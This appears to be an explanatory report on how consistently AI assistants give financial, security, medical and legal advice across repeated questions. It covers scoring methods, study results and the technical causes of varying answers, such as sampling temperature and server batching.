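One percentage isn't enough to compare portfolios of many products. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) uses the weighted Jaccard similarity, which adds up the smaller of the two weights for each product and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For example, 60/40 and 50/50 splits of the same two products score (50 + 40) / (60 + 50), or 0.82. Ross and Lo use the measure to check whether different clients get suspiciously similar portfolios, but it works equally well for comparing two answers to one client.

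### Free-text advice

Advice is often several paragraphs of text without numbers, and two answers can recommend the same thing even if every sentence differs, so the tester needs a way to compare their meanings.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, asked five models 270 real questions about digital security and privacy, ten times each. For every question they wrote a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Three language models extracted the sentences from each answer that bore on the checklist, so that greetings and asides would not count. A model's ten answers to a question form 45 pairs. For each pair, a smaller model estimated whether each set of sentences entailed the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. The average over all pairs is the consistency score.

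A common alternative is to convert each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, which places texts on similar subjects close together. This can place "keep your passwords in a password manager" close to "never keep your passwords in a password manager", even though they contradict each other. Kim and colleagues chose entailment because it can detect contradictions, and it matched their own judgement best when they inspected 50 pairs by hand. But a low entailment score doesn't prove a contradiction, because extra detail also reduces the score. For example, "hold 60% in stocks, mostly through a global index fund" entails "hold 60% in stocks", but the second doesn't entail the first.

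Instead of scoring pairs, a tester can sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and compute the semantic entropy:

*E* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*. Ten answers that all mean the same have an entropy of 0. Our seven "balanced" and three "conservative" answers have an entropy of 0.61, close to the 0.69 of an even split between two groups. This suits open questions where nobody knows the possible answers in advance. It takes no account of distance, so a client who hears 55% and 60% equally often gets the same entropy as one who hears 20% and 95%.

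These methods all use a model to compare answers, and it makes mistakes. If it recognises equivalent answers as the same only 90% of the time, a perfectly consistent adviser will have an average measured agreement of 0.90 instead of 1. Testers can correct for this by labelling a sample of pairs by hand to estimate *p*, the chance that the model classifies equivalent answers as the same, and *q*, the chance that it classifies different answers as the same. The corrected agreement is (measured agreement − *q*) / (*p* − *q*).

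Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, treats each "same meaning" verdict as a link between two answers, then finds tightly linked groups using spectral clustering, a standard technique. If the judging model misses the link between two answers but links both to the same eight others, the method will still tend to group them together. Liu proves that the estimated entropy converges to the true value as the number of answers grows, assuming, among other things, that the judging model's errors are random.

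Real errors may not be random. A model that always treats "moderate" and "balanced" as different will split one group into two no matter how many verdicts the tester collects. Models can also favor their own answers when judging. When Kim and colleagues used three models to score the quality of answers, two gave their own answers the highest average scores. The researchers averaged the three models' scores to reduce this bias.

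### Repeatability and reproducibility in medicine

Medical testing distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Draft guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, defines repeatability as the closeness of repeated measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility as their closeness under different conditions that the tester specifies in advance.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) turned these definitions into scores for language models. The study used 518 questions from the American medical licensing exam and the cases of 90 real patients with rare diseases that were hard to diagnose. Three models, all now old, each answered every question and case 100 times with each of five prompts, giving 912,000 answers. The prompts asked for different styles of reasoning, such as an intuitive judgement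 or a step-by-step update of probabilities.

Their repeatability corresponds to repeat consistency. Their reproducibility covers only part of session consistency, since a returning client may also have a new model version or a different conversation history. But telling a model to reason in a different style is a bigger change than most clients make when they reword a question.

For each property, Shyr and colleagues compute a semantic score and an internal score. The semantic repeatability score is the average similarity between the embeddings of the 100 answers to one prompt, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The rescaling makes the answers look more consistent, since an average of 0.6 becomes 0.8. For semantic reproducibility, they first average the embeddings for each prompt and then compare the averages. This isolates the effect of the prompt but removes the random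 variation that an individual patient would experience.

The internal scores use the model's probabilities for each next token. Internal repeatability is high when the model strongly favours one token at most steps. Internal reproducibility compares only how concentrated these probabilities are under different prompts, not which tokens they favour. In principle, a model that assigns 90% probability to meningitis under one prompt and 90% to migraine under another could get a perfect reproducibility score. The semantic scores are more relevant to advice because they at least compare what the model recommends.

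Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy in their data.

### Succeeding equally often

Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, usually measures consistency by success. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, five times per task, and defined outcome consistency as

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task *t*. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Five runs make the score a little generous, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time gets 0.2 on average instead of 0. Readers also found a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated this calculation, so figures from that version need care.

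Measuring only whether each attempt succeeds makes sense for booking a flight, where the customer mostly cares whether the booking went through, but it can mislead when applied to advice. Suppose a recommendation succeeds if it falls between 55% and 65% stocks. An adviser that answers 55%, 65%, 58%, 63% and 60% has an outcome consistency of 1, although its advice changes every time. An adviser that answers 0%, 95%, 20%, 80% and 10% also scores 1, because it fails every time.

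Rabanser and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording separately, as "prompt robustness", which is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can also hide changes on individual questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each wording, its prompt robustness is 1, even though up to 40 questions may have switched between right and wrong.

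A third measure, trajectory consistency, compares which actions an agent takes across runs and in what order. The nearest equivalent for advice would be whether the adviser gives the same reasons each time it recommends 60%, which matters to a firm that has to justify the figure.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, Pass^k, the probability that *k* runs of a task all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all runs. For example, if seven of ten sessions produced suitable recommendations, the estimated probability that three sessions would all do so is 35/120, or 0.29. In the paper's tests, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten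 times on about 36%.

McNemar's test can compare two versions of a system task by task. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the new version solves every time, and *c* the number that only the old version does. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above about 3.8 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For advice, *b* and *c* could count the clients who always receive a suitable recommendation from only the new or only the old version. Both numbers are worth reporting because if 20 clients gain and 20 lose, the statistic is zero even though 40 people are affected.

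An adviser can give consistent recommendations that still fail. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) includes an artificial adviser built to maximise agreement. It picked the same investments every time, but in 42% of runs it matched the expected investments and broke a constraint on the trades. Those runs would have passed a test based only on the chosen investments.

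### How many repeats are enough?

Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. An adviser that departs from its usual answer in 26% of sessions still has a 5% chance of giving that answer ten times in a row, so ten identical answers only rule out change rates above about 26% at the 95% confidence level. For *n* identical answers, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is why a firm needs about 300 passing runs to rule out rates above 1%.

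| Identical answers | Highest change rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These limits apply to one client, but an average across clients needs far fewer repeats per person. With only two answers per household, Bakshi and colleagues estimated Claude Sonnet 5.5's average gap at 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.2. They computed such intervals by bootstrap, drawing households at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculating the average, 2,000 times. Redrawing whole households rather than single answers matters because five answers about one household contain less information than one answer about each of five households.

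Żatuchin gives a rule for choosing the number of repeats from a pilot. Averaging *n* answers divides the within-client variance by *n*, so the reliability of the average is *σ*²_between / (*σ*²_between + *σ*²_within/*n*). For a reliability of at least 0.8, *n* must be at least 4 × *σ*²_within / *σ*²_between. In the earlier example, the within-client variance is 16 and the between-client variance is 400, so one session per client is enough. If the clients were more similar, with a between-client variance of only 4, the tester would need 16 sessions per client.

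His own data show the same contrast. Across 250 different questions about brands, one or two runs reached a reliability of 0.8. For five versions of a single question, five runs reached 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. In his simulations, five runs per prompt detected a large difference between two prompts less than a fifth of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting one required 15 to 25 runs.

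Żatuchin studied only brand recommendations, and he is affiliated with a company whose product uses the protocol. He first recommended fixed numbers of runs but withdrew them after finding that they were based on synthetic data. But the formula is standard, and a tester can apply it to a pilot on investment advice.

### Comparing similar clients

Cross-client consistency can be tested with matched pairs, in which two client profiles are identical except for one trait, such as gender. The test needs the average signed difference as well as the swing. Suppose an adviser recommends 3 points less to women and its random errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Noise alone produces a swing of 4.5 points between two answers, and the bias raises this only to 5.1. The signed average is the full 3 points, with a standard error of 0.4 for 200 pairs. But if a trait raises advice for some clients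 and lowers it for others, the signed average may be zero. In that case, repeating the identical prompt shows how much of the swing is noise.

Matched pairs are easy to interpret but test one attribute at a time. A conjoint experiment varies many attributes together and estimates the effect of each. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* described clients by nine attributes, including risk tolerance, horizon, age, gender and ethnicity. The study drew 1,000 of the 17,496 possible combinations, chosen so that the attributes were nearly uncorrelated. It then fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates an odds ratio for each attribute, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a riskier portfolio. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 50% chance to 60%.

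An experiment that finds no effect may have missed one too small for it to detect. With GPT-5.5, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.51 for gender and about 1.77 for a single ethnic group, so it could easily have missed an ethnic difference that moved a 50% chance to 60%. The profiles were also tidy lists of facts, and according to the study, traits may have more influence when clients describe themselves in their own words.

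Ross and Lo infer from the advice which client facts it depends on. They generated 1,000 client profiles by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads values evenly over the range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics nearly uncorrelated. They then trained a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the adviser's recommendations from the client's facts. The next step is to calculate each fact's share *s*ⱼ of the surrogate's predictive weight, and the concentration Σⱼ *s*ⱼ². With five facts, equal shares give a concentration of 0.2. If risk tolerance has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the concentration is 0.65, and the adviser is largely ignoring the rest of the profile.

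A tester can use this method without deciding which portfolio is right, and could add an irrelevant fact to check that its share is close to zero. But the method works only if the surrogate predicts the advice well. A poor fit might mean that the adviser combines facts in a complicated way, or that its answers are noisy, and the tester needs several answers per client to distinguish these. If the ICC is 0.96, noise accounts for only 4% of the variation, so a much worse fit must have another cause.

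### Changing answers and changing clients

Most tests use fixed personas, so a client described as having "moderate risk tolerance" keeps it throughout. But in the survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, 41% of households chose a different answer to the same risk question two years later. An adviser that follows the stated answer closely can pass every test with fixed personas and still give a returning client very different advice. Bakshi and colleagues point out that such tests reward this sensitivity, because they check that advice changes when the profile does.

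One proposed test pairs each client profile with a second answer from the same person, taken from a survey that interviewed people twice or from the firm's returning clients. The tester changes only that answer and measures how much the AI's advice changes. The result doesn't show whether the person's attitude really changed, so a large change in advice isn't necessarily a fault.

Bakshi and colleagues scripted three scenarios to separate the two possibilities. In scenario A, the client repeats her earlier answer. In B, she gives a different answer but explains, when asked, that she picked the wrong option. In C, she gives the same answer as in B but says she means it. The unwanted swing is the difference between the advice in A and in B, which should be close to zero. The response is how far the advice moves from A to C in the direction of her change.

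Three imaginary advisers all recommend 60% in scenario A. The first follows whatever the client ticked and recommends 75% in both B and C, so its unwanted swing and its response are both 15 points. The second recommends 60% to everybody and scores zero on both. The third recommends 61% in B and 75% in C, so its unwanted swing is 1 point and its response is 15. Ranking the advisers by unwanted swing alone would put the second first, although it is useless to a client whose attitude has changed.

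Kappa, the ICC and the swing-to-spread ratio offer some protection against an adviser like the second, since they compare noise with the differences between clients. But they count every difference, whatever its cause. An adviser that reliably recommended 20 points less to supporters of one football club would improve its ICC. The tester therefore has to measure how advice responds to particular material facts.

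One way to measure inconsistency is to trace a response curve. Bakshi and colleagues described each of 100 households eleven times, once for each answer on a 0–10 risk scale, and kept all other facts fixed. The curve shows whether advice moves in the right direction and whether it jumps between neighbouring answers. No consistency test can determine how steep the curve should be, because that depends on what counts as good advice.

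## How often does advice change when the same question is repeated?

Current chat assistants usually repeat their advice when the client gives complete facts and has only a few, clearly different options. They change it more often when the client describes her situation vaguely or when experts would disagree. Depending on the model and the question, the advice differs between two sessions with the same client anywhere from almost never to about half the time.

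### Choosing one of three portfolios

In May 2026, Nicolo Agliata and Tim Hasso ran the conjoint experiment in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model advised the same 1,000 imaginary clients five times. One prompt described a self-employed 28-year-old with an income of $300,000 and an aggressive risk tolerance, who had $200,000 to invest towards a house deposit in five years. It listed three portfolios with their expected return, volatility and worst past loss. Under the prompt's instructions, the model had to pick exactly one and could not send the client elsewhere for advice.

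| Model | Clients who got the same portfolio all five times | Chance that two sessions agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 92% |

(For GPT-5.5 and Claude, the last column follows from the model's kappa and its overall mix of recommendations.)

When a model changed its recommendation, it always moved the client by one step, never between the conservative and the aggressive portfolio. One step still shifts $60,000, or 30% of the client's $200,000. Agliata and Hasso describe the models' stability as 90% or higher, which is true for a client who asks twice, but over five sessions only Gemini reached 90%.

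The changes were concentrated among certain clients. If Claude had the same small chance of departing from its usual answer with every client, about 2% of clients would have received one portfolio three times and another twice. The published figures imply that about 7% did. These clients were almost equally likely to be recommended either portfolio, while most of the others would have received the same recommendation however many times they asked.

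The tidy profiles also made it fairly easy to give consistent advice, whereas a real client might call herself "a bit risk-averse" and forget to mention her investment horizon. Some profiles left little room for doubt. In parts of the data, the models recommended the conservative portfolio to every client with a conservative risk tolerance, so repeating the question could not reveal any variation.

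### Financial advice in plain language

Choukhmane and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary conversation, using short and often vague prompts that American adults had written for the study. Respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and only about a third included a dollar amount in that description. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, answered each prompt in at most 200 words.

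Those answers rarely gave a single number. GPT-5.2 might suggest keeping three to six months of expenses in a savings account and investing 15% to 25% of income. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the text into dollar amounts for spending and each type of investment, using fixed rules and the finances the respondent reported in the survey.

A change in the final figures could therefore come from new advice or from a new reading of the same advice. To separate the two, the researchers ran the whole process five times for each respondent, then kept one written answer fixed and repeated only the conversion five times. For each respondent they calculated the standard deviation of the five results. The medians were:

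| Steps repeated | Yearly spending | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the advice and converting it | $3,220 | 6.5 points |
| Converting it only | $335 | 1.6 points |

Most of the variation came from the written advice. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, and at these medians the conversion accounts for about 6% of the variance in the stock share.

A standard deviation of 6.5 points means that two sessions differ by about 7 points on average, assuming normally distributed errors. This may understate how much the advice varied, because Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly advised people where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone. A client might have $500,000 invested and be saving another $10,000 this year. If GPT-5.2 recommends putting the new money in stocks in one session and in bonds in the next, the advice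 is contradictory, but her overall stock share differs by only 2 points.

### Security questions

Kim and colleagues asked five models 270 security and privacy questions, ten times each. The questions also called for free-text advice, and the researchers counted a question as consistently answered if its average entailment score was above 0.5.

| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality (out of 10) |
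|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, was the most consistent and gave the worst advice. In one case, it told users that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts, which contradicts Google's guide.

The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If every matching pair scored 1 and every contradictory pair 0, a set of seven answers that say one thing and three that say the opposite would pass with an average of 0.53. (In practice, extra detail in some answers would lower that average.) A score of 97% therefore doesn't mean that users would get the same advice every time on 97% of questions.

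Some of the inconsistent answers directly contradicted each other. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a check of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. Other answers differed only in detail. Gemini twice gave the same default file permissions for Linux, but only one answer recommended stricter settings for private data, so a user who saw the other might leave her files more exposed. The percentages in the table don't distinguish these two kinds of inconsistency.

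### Decisions about treatment

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short hospital cases in which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to disagree. In March and April 2025 they put each case to six models in five fresh sessions each. The models were GPT-4o and o1 (both from 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenEvidence, a system trained on biomedical literature.

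| Decision | Models in favour, by majority of their five answers | Models that gave the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Give a blood transfusion at a borderline blood count | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Restart a blood thinner soon after a bleeding ulcer | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Send a patient home despite a slightly worse kidney test | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

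Landon and colleagues report that models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time, which is the most their measure can show. They counted the share of answers that matched the model's majority answer, and with five yes-or-no answers, at least three always match. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would still score 69% on average.

Two sessions with the same model on the same case disagreed 25% of the time, averaged over all six models and four cases. OpenEvidence never changed its recommendation, while two sessions with Grok 3 disagreed 55% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses differ. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only four cases. The scoring also treated "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so a small change in a model's leaning could count as a complete reversal.

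In all five sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against sending the kidney patient home, but each time it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in its reasoning. A doctor who repeated the question to check the answer would have kept getting the same advice.

Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested language models on 107 consecutive real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that specialists at a South Korean hospital had discussed together. Each model was given a written summary of the case and chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance and further evaluation. The researchers asked about each case four times, in new sessions with memory switched off.

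| Model | When queried | Later answers that differed from the first | Chance that two sessions agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 12.8% | 87.1% | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 0.535 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | after February 2026 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 0.572 |
| GPT-4o | November to December 2025 | 30.2% | 67.8% | 0.430 |

Gemini was the steadiest on every measure and GPT-4o, the 2024 model, the least steady. Whether GPT-5.2 or Claude was steadier depends on the measure. Comparing later answers with the first one makes a model look worse if its first answer is unusual, and Claude's first round looks unusual. It matched the hospital's decisions in 49% of cases, compared with an average of 63% in the other three rounds. This could be chance, or the provider could have changed something between rounds. The researchers did not keep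 exact query dates, so it is hard to tell which.

Some of the disagreement was about the order of treatment. Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first step, so "chemotherapy, then reassess for surgery" counted as chemotherapy. A model that switched between that plan and immediate surgery therefore changed its recommendation. Both plans may lead to an operation, but the order still matters a great deal to the patient.

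Stability alone would be a poor reason to choose one of these models. The specialists chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases. A program that recommended chemotherapy in every case would have matched them 72.0% of the time and never changed its answer. Counting only first answers, the best of the four models matched them 72.9% of the time.

### Legal questions

There is less evidence on legal advice, and some of it is out of date. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested models from 2024 on questions distilled from real court cases. GPT-4o was less stable than o1, and o1 was less stable than Claude 3.5. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 picked the winning side only slightly more often than chance, and Gemini 1.5 picked it less often than chance. The questions were evidently very hard for these models, and probably close ones for lawyers, so the results are weak evidence of how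 often an assistant would change its answer to a routine question, such as one about a parking fine.

National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports the results of 12,000 tests on four models. It does not give the prompts, the exact settings or the rule for deciding that two answers mean the same thing, so its percentages are hard to interpret and are not a sound basis for judging how consistent legal advice is.

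### Asking a different model

In the portfolio experiment, asking a different assistant was more likely to change the recommendation than asking the same one again. All three models had the same most frequent recommendation for 72.9% of clients. GPT-5.5 and Gemini agreed for 94.2% of clients, but Claude agreed with GPT-5.5 for 74.4% and with Gemini for 77.2%.

Random variation can't explain these gaps between the models, because taking the most frequent of five answers removes most of it and the disagreement ran almost entirely in one direction. Claude recommended a riskier portfolio than GPT-5.5 to 253 clients and a safer one to three. The models appear to follow different rules. GPT-5.5 and Gemini recommended less risk to clients saving for education than to otherwise identical clients saving for retirement, while Claude recommended more.

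Borderline clients are affected most. Agliata and Hasso used the pattern of each model's answers to estimate the chance that it would offer the aggressive portfolio to a single 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until retirement. The estimates were 4% for GPT-5.5, 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. They call this difference between models "platform risk", since a client who picks an assistant also picks an investment philosophy that nobody has described to them.

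*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a Vanderbilt Law School paper, tested whether five models would advise someone to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Both models were highly predictable, but a person using GPT-5 and a person using Claude would usually have received opposite advice about the same contract.

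### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Imagine an adviser with 100 clients. It gives 80 of them the same answer every time. The other 20 are close calls, and for each of them it picks one of two options at random, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Its behaviour never changes, but the result depends heavily on how a researcher tests it:

| Measure | All 100 clients | The 20 close calls only |
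|---|---|---|
| Clients who get five identical answers | 82% | 9% |
| Chance that two sessions agree | 90% | 52% |

Landon and colleagues deliberately tested only close calls, whereas the portfolio experiment drew from all combinations of client facts, including many easy ones. The cancer cases were a mix of easy and hard. Jo and colleagues did not report stability separately for each kind, but they found that the four models' first answers all contradicted the specialists in 17 cases. None of these involved the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons could not remove, for whom the decision was presumably clearer.

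The answer format also affects how often advice changes. An adviser that picks from a menu the portfolio nearest to its preferred stock share changes its choice only if that share crosses 45% or 75%. If clients' preferred shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the percentage chance that two sessions pick different portfolios is roughly twice the average gap between the sessions' preferred shares, in percentage points. The gaps of 0.6 to 4.2 points that Bakshi and colleagues measured with identical prompts would then imply a disagreement rate of about 1% to 8%. The portfolio experiment found a rate of 4% to 8%, so the two sets of results are compatible.

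By the same conversion, GPT-5.2's gap of about 7 points would produce disagreement noticeably more often, about 15% of the time. The model was older, the clients' prompts were vaguer and the advice was free text, and any of these could explain the difference. The conversion is also crude, because models tend to give round numbers such as 60%, which lie well away from both thresholds. A real menu would therefore probably hide more of the variation than this calculation suggests.

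### Which comparisons are valid?

The safest comparisons are between models in the same study, on the same cases and with the same measure. In the cancer study, which compared two generations of one provider's models this way, the chance that two sessions agree rose from 67.8% with GPT-4o to 74.5% with GPT-5.2. The improvement may be small, because the 95% intervals for kappa overlap (0.33 to 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.43 to 0.63 for GPT-5.2). ChatGPT also automatically routed each GPT-5.2 request to a faster or slower version of the model, which may have added variation.

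These studies don't show that AI gives less consistent advice in medicine than in finance, because the cancer patients were real and had five possible treatments, while the investors were invented and had three possible portfolios. Comparing the two fields would require testing the same models on cases that experts in each field judged to be similarly difficult.

Comparing one model's scores across studies can mislead too. GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% on security questions and 89.2% on portfolios, but this doesn't show that its security advice is steadier, because the security test allowed some disagreement among ten answers while the portfolio test required five identical choices.

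The studies do not support a general ranking of brands. Gemini was the most consistent in both the portfolio study and the cancer study, but these used different versions of it, and GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 were more consistent than it on security questions. The studies also tested different Claude models, Opus 4.7 in one and Sonnet 4.5 in another.

A model that answers a repeated prompt consistently may still change its answer when the question is put differently. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, answered 30 questions about the content of contracts. The researchers set up the request in four ways and ran each three times. Within each set-up, the model gave the same answers every time, so a test that only repeated the original request would have scored it as perfectly consistent. But changing the order in which it had to list its answers changed 7 of the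 30. Only 20 answers stayed the same across all twelve requests, and four of those were wrong every time. The task was labelling contracts, which is not the same as advising people.

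## Why do repeated questions get different answers, and what reduces the difference?

Random sampling is the best-known reason an AI adviser changes its answer. Developers used to be able to reduce this randomness with a simple setting, but many current models no longer offer it. The setting also didn't prevent differences caused by the wording of a question, by clients objecting to an answer, or by changes to the model and the web pages it reads, and it didn't fully remove the effects of rounding on the provider's servers.

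### Sampling and temperature

The software calculates the probability of each possible next token from the scores that the model computes:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward higher-scoring tokens. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

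The earlier adviser recommends 60%, 50% or 70% stocks with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. We assume here that a single token determines the figure.

| Temperature | Recommends 60% | Recommends 50% | Recommends 70% | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 39% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost never | 99.6% |
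| 0 | 100% | never | never | 100% |

Lowering the temperature helps much less when two answers are almost equally likely. If the model gives the answer 60% a probability of 0.51 and the answer 50% a probability of 0.49, a temperature of 0.2 only changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, and two responses still differ about half the time. Temperature zero makes the answer 60% every time, but a slight change to the prompt could switch it to 50%.

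At temperature zero, a model picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely recommendation. Suppose an answer has a 0.4 probability of opening with the client's fear of losses and then recommending 45% stocks. Three other openings, each with probability 0.2, all lead to 60%. At temperature 1, the model recommends 60% in six answers out of ten. At temperature zero, it always opens with the fear of losses and recommends 45%.

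In two finance audits from 2026, setting the temperature to zero barely changed the recommendations. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Gemini 3.1 Pro advised each of the 1,000 imaginary clients once more at temperature zero. It recommended the conservative portfolio to 46.8% of them, compared with 47.1% at the default temperature of 1. For 97.0% of clients, the new answer matched the most common of the five earlier ones.

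A sixth answer from Gemini at the default temperature would have matched the most common of its first five about as often as the answer at temperature zero did. Judging by how often those five agreed with each other, it would have matched for roughly 96% to 98% of clients. The researchers also ran the check only once per client, so it can't show whether two answers at temperature zero agree with each other, which is what a client who asks twice would notice.

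Bakshi and colleagues used temperature zero to test whether sampling explains why advice changes so much when a client states a different willingness to take risk. They asked again about 100 households, changing only that answer, and the recommended stock share moved by 12.1 to 17.6 points on average, depending on the model, compared with 11.8 to 18.2 points at the default settings. Sampling therefore doesn't explain the change. The test provides little information about the much smaller gaps between answers to identical prompts.

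It is also unclear whether every model in that check ran at temperature zero. Bakshi and colleagues warn that some providers may not apply the setting to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They also sent their requests through a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers. OpenRouter's router ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, according to the company's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A tester using such a router could set the temperature to zero and unknowingly test the model at its default temperature.

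OpenAI's software at least reports when it rejects a temperature setting. A developer quoted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* asked for a temperature of 0.1 and got an error message stating that the model accepted only the default of 1. The portfolio study could not repeat its check on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 because neither provider lets users set the temperature for these models. However, a developer's table in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning is switched off.

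Developers can often set the reasoning effort instead, which guides how much a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI presents this setting as a trade-off between quality, speed and cost, and it does not replace temperature. More reasoning might lead two runs to the same conclusion, but it also adds more tokens at which they can diverge.

Removing the randomness can make a system worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three small computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating ordinary software, at temperature zero and with the rounding problem described below fixed. For an agent built on the Qwen model, the chance of solving a task three times in a row fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Giving that agent one fixed plan to follow in every run brought the figure back to 21.9%, no better than before. The other two agents improved, OpenCUA from 12.5% to 18.0% and UI-TARS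 from 15.2% to 20.5%.

### Rounding and other people's requests

Even at temperature zero, a server can return different answers to the same prompt, because computers round their results and the order of additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. A language model needs an enormous number of additions to compute its scores.

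Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that if a graphics chip repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it gets exactly the same result each time. The common explanation for the change in order, that the chip's many processing units work in parallel and finish unpredictably, is therefore mostly wrong.

The main cause is that servers process several people's requests together, in a batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip in use. The 45-year-old client's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are asking questions at the same time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. The content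 of the other requests doesn't affect her answer. Only the order of the additions in her own calculation changes, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42*.

These errors are tiny, so they change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and further differences followed.

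Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smaller Llama model. They first processed 350 requests one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server would batch them. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched directly after it.

Texts that differ in wording can still agree in substance. For example, both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. These experiments compared texts, so they don't show how often rounding alone changes the advice. It presumably does so mostly when the options are nearly tied and a small numerical difference is enough to change the recommendation.

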